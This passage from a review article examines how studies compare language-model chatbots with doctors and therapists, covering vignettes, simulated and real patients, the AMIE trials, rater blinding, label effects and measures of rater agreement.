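A written vignette gives the model and the human professionals the same patient, so neither gets an easier case. But a therapist who is unsure what a patient feels can normally ask her, and with a vignette the therapist has to guess. Nobody learns whether the reply would have comforted the patient or misunderstood her. *MTDiag* (2026), a dataset of diagnostic conversations, notes that patients may also resist a diagnosis or try to renegotiate it after hearing it. A fixed case can't include these reactions either.

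The trainees also had 90 minutes to answer 30 open questions and 20 multiple-choice questions by hand, an average of less than two minutes per question. Napiwotzki and colleagues sensibly limit their conclusion to single replies and call for trials in ongoing therapy.

### Rebuilding a session from the client's own words

In *Therapy as an NLP Task*, Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024) wanted to compare whole sessions without exposing distressed people to an untested chatbot. They used 27 public transcripts from an online service where peer counsellors (volunteers with some training) offer a single session of cognitive behavioural therapy by text. They rebuilt each session with a GPT model in the counsellor's place. Seven of the service's counsellors had spent more than a year refining the model's prompt and had tested it in 109 sessions about their own problems.

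The researchers took the client's side of each rebuilt session from the original transcript. For example, when the model asked how a thought about a new job made the client feel, they pasted in what the client had told the human counsellor about feeling worried and stressed. Three licensed psychologists then scored both versions on the CTRS without knowing which was which.

The psychologists found the volunteers better at understanding clients, working with them and asking questions that led them to their own conclusions. They found the model better at sticking to the techniques and at setting an agenda, where it scored 3.2 out of 6 against the volunteers' 2.4. They criticised the volunteers for drifting off topic and the model for lecturing. Long replies had probably helped ChatGPT in the Reddit study, but here they counted against the model because it dominated the conversation. This is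 a good reason to doubt that raters who like one long reply would also like a whole conversation of them.

The method keeps the client's words the same, so the client can't react to the model. Suppose a volunteer wins a client's confidence with small talk, and she then admits that she is afraid her husband will leave. The reconstruction gives the model this admission even if it has done nothing to win her confidence. If the model instead asks about something the client never discussed, the closest available message may fit badly and make the model seem to have lost track of the conversation. The client also can't object that the model has misunderstood her, so the psychologists couldn't see whether it would recover. Scores for collaboration are especially hard to interpret because the client's messages were fixed before the model replied.

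The choice of sessions may have favoured the volunteers, because clients gave permission to publish after their sessions had ended, and those who had a bad session may have been less willing to agree. The researchers asked peer counsellors to confirm that the rebuilt sessions reflected the clients' original experiences. This check helps guard against careless editing, but it doesn't address any of these problems.

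### Letting another model play the patient

A simulated patient can respond to whatever the doctor says and repeat the same case as often as researchers like. In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients to measure how much the format matters. They turned each of 1,387 diagnostic cases into a record with 24 fields. First, a model read the whole record and named the diagnosis. Then the same model saw only a short note from the patient's chart and had up to 20 turns to interview a simulated patient, whose answers came from the same record.

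All fifteen models did worse in the interview, by between 13 and 39 percentage points. These five show the range:

| Model | Correct diagnosis from the whole record | Correct diagnosis after an interview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% |
| HuatuoGPT | 60.6% | 35.9% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | 52.4% | 25.6% |
| Phi-4 | 33.2% | 19.8% |

The ranking changed as well. HuatuoGPT, a model built for medicine, was about seven points behind GPT-4o on the records but four points ahead after the interviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost all of its 11-point lead over Seed-2.0-Mini. A test on written cases may therefore fail to show which of two models is better, even if its scores are used only to rank them.

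A panel reading these interviews might have noticed little wrong. Between 90% and 99% of the models' questions were relevant, but they uncovered only 10% to 37% of the record, and the models usually stopped before they had used all their turns. Asking more didn't reliably help, since Kimi-K2.5 had the best accuracy in interviews but covered only 14% of the record. Accuracy depended on finding the few facts that distinguish one disease from another, and a rater can easily miss that a question was never asked.

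Some of the drop probably reflects how much information the written case supplied, not poor interviewing. Many of the cases come from exam questions, which often include findings that a patient could hardly report. Any doctor who has to ask for everything will also know less than one who reads the full record.

The other difficulty is that simulated patients may not behave like real ones. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to rate how realistic the simulated users were in 90 conversations from VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 4 for how realistically the users presented their problems and 3 for how realistically they communicated. Some clinicians said the users repeated themselves. Communication ratings averaged 3.21 when Gemini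 3 played the user and 2.52 when Claude Opus 4.1 did.

A more serious problem is that the simulated users often didn't follow their instructions. The developers had told some to speak openly about suicidal thoughts and others to reveal little. Clinicians' ratings of openness matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time, although most mismatches were by a single level. Chatbots most need testing with people who only hint at suicide, and doing this well requires simulated users who reliably hold back. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level more often, 71.6% of the time, but when they didn't match, clinicians nearly always saw less risk than the developers had intended.

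Simulated users are also the cheapest way to find out whether a model gets worse over a very long conversation, but in practice the time needed to read the transcripts limits their length. Bentley and colleagues stopped each conversation at 20 turns or 4,000 words to standardise the time clinicians spent on rating, so their panel could not have seen a decline that began later.

### Ordinary people with someone else's symptoms

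In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested language models in conversations with members of the public. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK each read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined that the symptoms were their own. They chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

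Four doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario. When researchers gave the models the full text, the models named at least one of these conditions in 94.9% of cases. When people described the scenario in their own words, the models mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of conversations. People then included one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. Information was therefore lost both when people described the symptoms to the model and when they decided what to take from its reply.

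The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. The opening message left out important information in 16 of them, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Compared with people who used a chatbot, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. A panel of doctors that had seen only the models' answers to the complete scenarios would have had good reason to recommend the models.

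The study has limits as a test of live conversation. None of the participants was ill, and each was paid £2.25. Someone with a real headache can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. The models tested are old, and later ones may be better at getting information from people. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will carry over to real users.

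The team also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated people named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones. They were also too alike, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. For naming conditions, how hard a scenario was for simulated people had no relationship to how hard it was for real people. A developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated how well real people would do and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

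### AMIE and the patient-actors

Patient-actors can improvise while still giving each responder the same case. The AMIE study used actors this way. Two examination centres, in Canada and India, prepared its 159 scenarios, each with a correct diagnosis and a list of acceptable alternatives. For each scenario, an actor had two consultations by text chat, one with AMIE and the other with one of 20 primary care physicians. Because both sides meet the same simulated patient in this crossover design, a difficult case is equally difficult for each. Tu and colleagues randomised the order, since an actor may tell the story better the second time.

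Each consultation lasted no more than 20 minutes. The actors didn't know whether they were talking to a physician or to AMIE, and both AMIE and the physicians were told not to reveal it. Afterwards, the actor rated the conversation, while AMIE or the physician listed three to ten possible diagnoses and proposed a plan. Three specialists in the relevant field then scored each transcript and set of answers. They knew the correct diagnosis but not whether the answers came from AMIE or a physician. The design required 318 consultations and 954 sets of specialist ratings, which helps explain why few teams attempt it.

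The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 scales. They found no significant difference on the other two, which were whether each side avoided making things up and whether it correctly advised the patient to be seen in person or by video. The actors rated AMIE higher on 25 of 26 scales. They found no significant difference in how well each side acknowledged mistakes, but that scale was relevant in only 46 cases.

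These results are impressive, but the 30 wins are not independent, because the same three specialists filled in all the scales for a case, and someone who likes a consultation will tend to rate it higher on many of them. AMIE also wrote much more than the physicians, and Tu and colleagues accept that its longer, better structured replies may explain part of its lead in empathy.

AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate. Tu and colleagues checked whether the correct diagnosis appeared in the first entry of each list, the first two, and so on up to the first ten, and AMIE did better every time. The longer comparisons favoured AMIE because the physicians listed only 5.36 diagnoses on average, but it also did better when only the first entry counted.

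AMIE could have won because it asked better questions or because it made better use of the answers. To separate the two, Tu and colleagues had AMIE produce lists of diagnoses from the transcripts of the physicians' consultations. These lists were about as accurate as the ones AMIE made from its own conversations, and both were more accurate than the physicians' lists. They infer that AMIE and the physicians were about equally good at gathering information and that AMIE was better at interpreting it. An automated system scored this test, but the system's results in the main comparison had followed the same pattern as the specialists' judgments.

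If that inference is right, a vignette containing the same facts might have shown most of AMIE's advantage in diagnosis without any conversation. But the actors may have made the questioning easy. They were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners who had experience of these examinations and probably knew which details a doctor needs. AMIE and the doctors had both gathered enough for an accurate list of possible diagnoses within the first ten turns. The people in Bean and colleagues' study were much less helpful. In a separate test with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had low English literacy.

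The test also did not have physicians read AMIE's conversations. If they had, and had done no better than with their own, the case that the difference lay in reasoning would be considerably stronger.

### How much did text chat hold the physicians back?

Tu and colleagues warn that the physicians were not used to consulting by text chat. Doctors usually write to patients about things like repeat prescriptions or test results, whereas AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated text consultations.

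A later pilot study, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), gives some idea of the size of this handicap. AMIE and primary care physicians consulted with patient-actors by text, audio or video, and an automated system scored them against criteria for each case.

| | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking, physicians | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
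| History-taking, AMIE | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Reasoning and diagnosis, physicians | 75.0% | 80.0% | 76.2% |
| Reasoning and diagnosis, AMIE | 92.5% | 90.0% | 97.5% |

AMIE's lead over the physicians in history-taking was 21 points by text but less than one point by audio. Its lead in reasoning was at least 10 points in every channel. The margins of error are wide, but the pattern suggests that text chat hindered the physicians' history-taking much more than their reasoning.

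This does not necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that physicians gathered information as well as AMIE did by text, because the two studies measured different things. The pilot scored how well each side took the history, while the earlier test checked only whether the conversation contained enough information for AMIE to make a diagnosis. A doctor can miss many items on a checklist and still ask the few questions needed for a diagnosis.

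### One session against one session

We can learn little from a single live session. *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT-3.5* (Acevedo, Aneja and colleagues, 2025) compared one transcript from a psychiatrist with one from ChatGPT-3.5. The 75 raters gave the psychiatrist the top score more often for setting an agenda (52% against 28%), asking the patient for feedback (29% against 9%) and guided discovery, or helping patients to reach their own conclusions (24% against 12%). The researchers describe the two as similar in understanding the patient's inner reality, but they report a statistically significant difference on that item (36% against 19%).

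These figures show fairly precisely how professionals judged those two transcripts, but they provide almost no evidence of how ChatGPT would have done on a second attempt with the same patient. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025), a press release about the study, claimed in its headline that "human therapists" surpass ChatGPT, although the comparison included only one human therapist.

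### Live therapy sessions with hundreds of people

Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, published in *Nature Medicine* as *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*. In its randomised part, 227 people had live, unscripted text sessions with one of three kinds of responder: a standard language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same model with an added clinical reasoning system called the Limbic Layer, or one of six licensed human therapists. Twenty-two clinicians then scored the transcripts on the CTRS without knowing the source.

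The clinicians scored models with the Limbic Layer above the human therapists on every dimension, including empathy and session structure. These models also scored 43% higher on average than the standard models. The company Limbic developed the system and has a commercial interest in this result, which it publicised in a press release on Business Wire.

Because the participants could say whatever they liked, the models had to ask questions, pace the conversation and recover from missteps in ways that a vignette doesn't require. This makes the study much better evidence about conversation than a panel's scores for single replies. Its findings were nearly the opposite of those of Iftikhar and colleagues, whose psychologists found the model rigid and poor at collaboration. The Limbic participants could respond to the model, whereas the clients in the rebuilt sessions could not, which may explain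 some of the difference. But the two studies also used different systems and different human baselines, so we can't tell how much.

The human side of the Limbic comparison is weaker than the AI side. Limbic reports that, on one of the clinicians' ratings, 74.3% of its AI sessions beat the top tenth of human sessions. There were only six therapists, so that top tenth may come largely from one or two of them. The therapists also had to work by text, and the AMIE pilot shows how much that can lower a professional's performance.

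### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes AMIE's conversations with 100 patients of a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before a scheduled urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the physician, who received the transcript. Eight weeks later, the researchers used the patients' records to establish the final diagnosis. The study later appeared in *The Lancet*, according to Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

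AMIE had listed the right diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointments. Physicians who didn't know the source compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic's own staff. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they judged the clinic's plans more practical and better value for money. AMIE did not repeat the clear lead it had over physicians in the actor study, even though this version ran on a newer and stronger base model.

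The clinic's staff had several advantages over the physicians in the actor study. They saw patients in person or through their usual telehealth system, could look up their records, and could examine those who came in. They could also read AMIE's conversation with the patient before the appointment, so the human baseline partly reflected AMIE's help. Brodeur and colleagues wanted each side to work in its natural form, and they acknowledge that this gave the physicians more information. The result helps show how AMIE's suggestions compare with ordinary care at that clinic, but not which side is better at diagnosis when both have the same information.

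Real patients also did things that a script rarely includes. Two wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their chart. The researchers had to remove both conversations because one involved pregnancy and the other mental health, topics the study excluded.

This realism took time, money and close supervision. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. Of the patients eligible to take part, 140 agreed by phone, 114 started a chat and 100 completed one. Recruitment was so slow that the researchers doubled the payment from $25 to $50. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it at any time. None of the supervisors had to, but they stepped in with a comment or correction three times according to Brodeur and colleagues, or as many as six times according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

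As a precaution, clinic staff had already determined that none of these patients needed emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would recognise a real emergency. A written vignette about a heart attack can test that without risk to anyone, which is why written cases remain useful for rare and dangerous situations. However, a good written answer doesn't prove that the model would have discovered the emergency by itself.

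### What the participant feels and the reader can't see

A transcript doesn't show what it was like to take part in the conversation. Its readers don't wait for replies, struggle to type out a list of medicines or wonder who else will see what they type. This seemed to matter little in the AMIE actor study, since specialists and actors both preferred AMIE. But in the two studies with live participants who were not professional actors, the readers were more enthusiastic than the participants.

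In Limbic's study, clinicians scored the AI sessions above the human ones, but participants' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. In Boston, physicians rated AMIE higher than patients did on all four items that both groups scored, which covered empathy, the patient's welfare, and how well AMIE understood and addressed the patient's concerns. The patients' ratings were also lower than those of the actors in earlier AMIE studies, and fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Real patients differed most from actors on trust, probably because an actor with an invented illness has no private information to protect.

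These gaps may have more mundane explanations. The Boston patients talked only to AMIE, so they had no human conversation in the same format to compare it with. They also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them more generous. The Limbic study didn't find a difference between participants' ratings, but that doesn't prove that the sessions felt equally good.

Participants can also fail to notice bad advice. In Bean and colleagues' study, two people sent a chatbot very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. The chatbot correctly told one to get emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second person had little chance of recognising how dangerous that advice was, but a doctor reading the transcript should see it immediately.

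## Does blinding work when raters can recognise a model's style?

Raters who know that a chatbot wrote a reply may score it too harshly or too generously. *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema* acknowledges this possible bias in its 67 doctors and therapists, who knew they were scoring ChatGPT's advice. Blinding should prevent this, but raters can still see the writing style, and in some studies they identified the model's replies from the text more often than expected by chance. Experiments that vary the label suggest that it usually affects scores less than the difference between the texts does, although most of these experiments used lay readers.

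### What researchers hide, and from whom

The basic procedure, as in the Reddit study, is to delete giveaway phrases and shuffle the replies. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, did this for 70 questions about medicines that health professionals had sent to Hannover Medical School. They removed sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence", put the physicians' and ChatGPT-3.5's answers in random order and labelled them A and B. Random order stops raters from identifying the chatbot's answer by its position, but they may still recognise its style.

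Some teams therefore standardise the format too. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, compared GPT-4 with the professionals who answer readers' letters in a Swedish newspaper. They told the model to imitate a psychologist writing for such a column, and edited out signs of AI writing such as bullet points. The format was less controlled in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, where each text was labelled only with a case number and a question number. The clinicians had a suggested length of 150 to 250 words, but GPT-5.1 had no word limit, so raters could still have recognised its texts by their length.

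The strictest option is not to tell raters that AI is involved, since they are less likely to notice a chatbot if they aren't looking for one. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, had eleven research assistants code the wording of replies from the Reddit study by Ayers and colleagues, and never mentioned chatbots while training them. This is harder with professionals, who by now probably suspect AI whenever a survey shows them two anonymous answers. In a live conversation, researchers also have to blind the person taking part, as the AMIE team did with its patient-actors.

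Many early papers didn't report whether their raters were blinded. Of the 142 health studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed in 2024, 41 (29%) said that the raters were blind to the source, 20 (14%) used unblinded raters, and 80 (56%) gave no information. Some of these studies tested a model on its own, so there was less need for blinding. Reporting may also have improved since then.

### How often raters guess right

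In the Danish study of replies to patients in an online therapy programme, raters could often tell whether a therapist or the model had written an unlabelled reply. They correctly identified 79% of the therapists' replies and 63% of the model's, although Lamm and colleagues had predicted that they would do no better than chance.

The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 71%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Averaging them prevents raters from scoring well just by favouring one answer. A rater who always answered "human" would identify every therapist's reply and none of the model's, and so would score 50%.

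The Danish raters did lean towards "human". They gave that answer for 79% of the therapists' replies and 37% of the model's, or 58% of the time overall. Psychologists separate this kind of lean from the ability to tell two things apart with a measure called discriminability, or d′:

d′ = z(0.79) − z(0.37) = 0.81 − (−0.33) = 1.14

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that raters can't tell the sources apart. A rater with a d′ of 1.14 and no bias toward either source would identify the source correctly about 72% of the time, so these raters were only partly blind.

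This calculation uses group averages, so a few raters could have recognised nearly everything while others were guessing. Each rater judged only five replies of each kind, which is too few to tell from individual scores. Those scores varied about as much as they would by chance if all the raters were equally good. The standard deviations were 20 and 21 percentage points, and five guesses at these rates would give about 18 and 22. With only ten replies, one or two distinctive ones could also have greatly affected the result.

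Raters often said that they took a reply for human because it was informal, unstructured or uneven in style, which suggests that these traits helped them identify the therapists' replies. Polished writing was a weaker clue that the model had written a reply because, as Lamm and colleagues point out, experienced therapists can write polished text too. The translator tried to keep the therapists' quirks, which probably weakened the blinding. The four therapists who wrote the replies were also raters. The researchers discarded their quality scores for their own replies and the model's matching ones, but the therapists may still have recognised their colleagues' writing.

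Other raters have leaned the opposite way. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals saw ten messages from GPT-3.5 and ten from doctors. They identified 73% of GPT-3.5's messages but only 50% of the doctors', a balanced accuracy of about 62% and a d′ of 0.61. The 43 clinicians in the Swedish newspaper study were right 45% of the time, which Franke Föyen and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. Imitating the column's style and removing the bullet points may well have made the AI's answers harder to recognise.

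Raters' experience with AI also affects whether blinding works. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes these users as "accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text". Its expert annotators were mostly editors, writers and proofreaders who had used AI assistants extensively. Doctors who couldn't recognise a chatbot's reply in 2023 might recognise it after three years of using chatbots, although newer models may also be harder to recognise. Researchers therefore can't assume that a blinding procedure that worked in one study will work with other texts and raters.

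### What a guess can tell us

A rater's guess about whether a human or a model wrote a reply is hard to interpret if she has also just scored the reply. She may have scored it highly because she thought a human wrote it, or decided that a human wrote it because it seemed good.

In the Swedish study, this association was strong: clinicians gave replies they attributed to experts an average of 4.12 out of 5 for emotional empathy, against 2.42 for replies they attributed to AI. GPT-4's replies actually scored slightly higher than the experts', at 3.45 against 3.05. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret the first gap as a bias towards experts. They may be right, but the study didn't assign beliefs about authorship at random. The clinicians couldn't tell the two sources apart, so they may have guessed from how warm a reply seemed. If they expected experts to be warmer, they would have attributed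 the colder replies to AI, and the same gap would appear even if their beliefs had no effect on their scores.

*When ELIZA meets therapists*, which compared ChatGPT's replies with therapists', has the same problem. These are its average ratings, grouped by the true author and by the author that participants guessed:

| True author | Guessed a therapist | Guessed ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29.97 | 25.50 |
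| Therapist | 28.80 | 22.74 |

The paper calls the difference between the columns "attribution bias", but participants' own guesses determined which column each reply went in. The difference between the rows, which group replies by their actual source, is more useful. ChatGPT scored higher both among replies that people thought a therapist had written and among those they thought ChatGPT had written, so recognition alone is unlikely to explain its lead. Panel studies should therefore report all four averages, though these are not experimental evidence, because the quality of a reply may have influenced the guess.

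Better questions about authorship would also help. In the Danish survey, the guess was on the same page as the scores, so raters knew from the first reply that AI might have written it. Researchers could instead wait until all the scoring is finished, then show the replies again and ask who wrote them. They could also ask how confident each rater is, which helps to distinguish recognition from random guessing. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, used a scale from 0 to 100 to measure patients' beliefs about who had written their feedback.

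Raters' reasons for guessing who wrote a reply also help show whether they recognised a style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) required readers to explain every choice between two literary passages, because the causes of a preference are otherwise unclear. A rater who explains her guess by pointing to uneven punctuation has probably recognised a style, while one who says that the reply was kind has probably inferred the author from the reply's quality.

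Researchers could also have different people do the guessing. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) gave 251 judges pairs of documents about remote work and asked only which one a human had written. A second group of doctors could do the same with the replies a panel scores. This would show how recognisable the replies are without alerting the panel, but it wouldn't show what the panel's doctors believed.

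The standard summary of such guesses in drug trials is the blinding index, which the biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004. It is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, calculated separately for each group, with "don't know" counting as neither. Random guessing would score 0, a score of 1 means that everyone guessed correctly, and a negative score means that most guesses were wrong. The Danish raters would score 0.58 for the therapists' replies and 0.26 for the model's. Kaur's raters would score 0 for the doctors' messages and 0.46 for GPT-3.5's.

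Readers have to consider the two scores together, because a panel that always answered "human" would get 1 for the human replies and −1 for the model's without recognising anything. The index also doesn't show why people guessed as they did. A rater who likes a reply may conclude that a doctor wrote it, just as a patient who recovers in a drug trial may conclude that she had the real drug.

### Does knowing the source change the scores?

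Recognising the model distorts a comparison only if raters then score it differently. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, PLOS Digital Health, 2026) appears to show that they don't. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital put 25 of their own clinical dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, a model for healthcare, and rated the responses knowing which model had produced them. They then submitted 25 new dilemmas and rated, without knowing the source, 75 responses from the same models and 25 written by human researchers who had searched the literature by hand. The physicians' median satisfaction was 4.0 out of 5 for both the 75 unblinded and the 75 blinded model responses (p = 0.90).

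Other things besides the label changed between the stages. In the first, the physicians wrote their own prompts, could ask up to ten questions per dilemma and saw the unedited output. In the second, researchers did the prompting and gave every response a similar layout, length and style. The dilemmas also differed. Any of these changes could have shifted the scores enough to cancel out an effect of the label. The physicians also knew that one of the four responses to each blinded dilemma was human, so they may have tried to spot it.

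A result of "no significant difference" is also weak evidence here, because the effect of a label may well be too small to detect. Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that the smallest difference they could detect with simple matched pairs was 0.26 to 0.52 points, depending on how much the ratings varied.

Even blinding that perfectly hides a response's source can't make raters check its content. In the study, about 65% of the papers that GPT-o1 cited did not exist, yet the physicians were no less satisfied with its responses.

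*Revealing the source* (Jain, Pareek and Carlbring, 2024) asked participants to rate the same messages from ChatGPT and professionals twice, first blind and then six months later with the sources revealed. Only ratings of authenticity shifted towards the professionals. Using the same messages both times is a strength, but everyone rated them blind first, so the shift could partly reflect changes in opinions about AI over those six months.

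### Randomising the label

To isolate the effect of a label, researchers have to assign it at random, regardless of who wrote the text. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues did this in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (JAMA Network Open, 2025). In late 2023, 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee in North Carolina read replies to messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. Physicians or GPT-3.5 had written each reply, and the researchers randomly attributed it to a human, to AI or to nobody.

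People were more satisfied with GPT-3.5's replies than with the physicians' by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, regardless of how the replies were labelled. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with labelling it as human-written, and by 0.09 compared with no label. The label's effect did not detectably depend on who had actually written the reply. Replies labelled as human-written scored similarly to unlabelled ones, which suggests people assumed a human author unless told otherwise. They may no longer assume this, now that far more people use chatbots.

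The 0.13 is more trustworthy than the 0.30 as a general estimate. The study used only three messages, so the difference between authors depends on a few texts, whereas the label comparison used the same texts under every label.

Ruben and colleagues used many more texts. They took 65 questions from the Reddit study and had 1,454 people recruited online each read one question with one reply. They told some readers the truth about the author and misled the others. Readers then rated empathy from 1 to 5:

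| | Told a physician wrote it | Told a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The label changed the average by 0.25 to 0.35 points, while the real author changed it by about 1 point. ChatGPT's replies scored higher even when readers thought a chatbot had written them and a physician had written the others. This is good evidence that blinding problems did not cause ChatGPT's lead in the Reddit study, at least among lay readers.

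The experiment has a flaw, however. The researchers recruited 2,484 people and kept only those who passed several checks, including remembering who had supposedly written the reply. The final sample has 978 people who thought they were reading a physician and only 476 who thought they were reading a chatbot. If the groups started out equal, the checks removed far more people from the chatbot group, and the two remaining groups may have differed in how they felt about AI.

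Other experiments have mostly also found that people favour text they think a human wrote. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants, in which people found identical AI replies more empathetic when they thought a human had written them. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose AI-written literary passages 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the labels said a human had written them. AI models acting as judges showed an even larger bias, so researchers need to blind them too.

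A reply's label as AI or human can also matter as much as its text. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but the advantage disappeared when people believed the replies came from AI.

Beliefs about the source may have less influence on whether treatment works. Hlynsson and colleagues gave people with social anxiety written feedback from either a therapist or an AI, and randomly varied what they told participants about its source. Before treatment, participants found feedback from a human more credible. What they were told had no detectable effect on their symptoms or on their relationship with whoever wrote the feedback. But the trial stopped early, with 263 participants instead of the planned 480. Each group had only about 44 people, so the trial could easily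 have missed a modest effect.

### Are experts any different?

The randomised evidence on professionals is thinner and comes from a different task. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some physicians it came from AI. The 138 radiologists rated it lower when they thought it came from AI. The estimated effect was about half that of making the advice wrong (0.53 against 1.00).

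Among 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who know less about X-rays, the effect was 0.22 and not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups is 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.22. A difference that size could easily have arisen by chance, so it is not good evidence that expertise makes people more biased against AI.

The result did not repeat in a follow-up with 222 physicians, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), which used only correct advice. On a seven-point scale, the AI label raised radiologists' ratings by 0.02 points and lowered the other physicians' by 0.04, and neither change was significant. These figures don't support the abstract's statement that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice.

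Neither experiment involved empathy or a conversation with a patient, where professionals may have stronger feelings about AI. We can still use the lay results to estimate roughly how much imperfect blinding could have affected scores in the Danish study. Raters judged 79% of the therapists' replies to be human-written and 37% of the model's, a difference of 42 percentage points. If believing that a human wrote a reply adds *b* points to its score, recognition favoured the therapists by 0.42 × *b* points. If *b* is between 0.13 (from the patient messages) and 0.35 (the largest effect in Ruben's experiment), that advantage is between 0.05 and 0.15 points.

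The model led by 0.22 points in empathy, and perfect blinding might have made that lead somewhat larger. The two sides were only 0.04 points apart in overall quality, so a bias of this size could have hidden a small lead for the model. The calculation assumes that Danish clinicians react to AI as American lay readers do. If AI impressed them instead, the bias would have favoured the model. A research team could measure *b* for its own panel by setting aside some replies, attributing them at random to a therapist or an AI, and having a separate group of the same kind of professionals score them.

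## How is agreement between expert raters measured?

Even raters who can't tell who wrote a reply often give it different scores from one another. Researchers summarise these differences with several statistics, and the same ratings can look excellent on one and poor on another. One reason is that agreement and reliability differ. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020), a guide to these statistics, defines agreement as how far raters give the same answer, and reliability as how consistently they tell different responses apart.

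An invented example shows how the statistics work. Two doctors score six replies for empathy from 1 to 5:

| Reply | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth | 3 | 2 |
| Fifth | 3 | 2 |
| Sixth | 2 | 1 |

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The doctors gave the same score only to the second reply, so their exact agreement is one in six, or 17%. But suppose the researchers only want to know whether each reply is good, meaning a score of 4 or 5. Doctor A then rates three replies as good and Doctor B rates two. They disagree only about the third reply, so their agreement is five in six, or 83%.

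Percentage agreement is easy to understand, but two people who labelled the replies without reading them would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the doctors would agree if each called the same share of replies "good" but chose them at random. Doctor A says "good" half the time and Doctor B a third of the time. By chance, they would both say "good" for 1/2 × 1/3 of the replies and both say "not good" for 1/2 × 2/3 of them, for a total of 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

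The result also depends on the pass mark. With the same scores but a pass mark of 3, Doctor A passes five replies and Doctor B still passes two. Agreement falls to 50% and kappa to 0.18.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa only works for two raters who have both rated everything, as Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, explains. Many panels have more raters, and each rater scores only some of the responses. Krippendorff's alpha can handle both, and it starts from disagreement:

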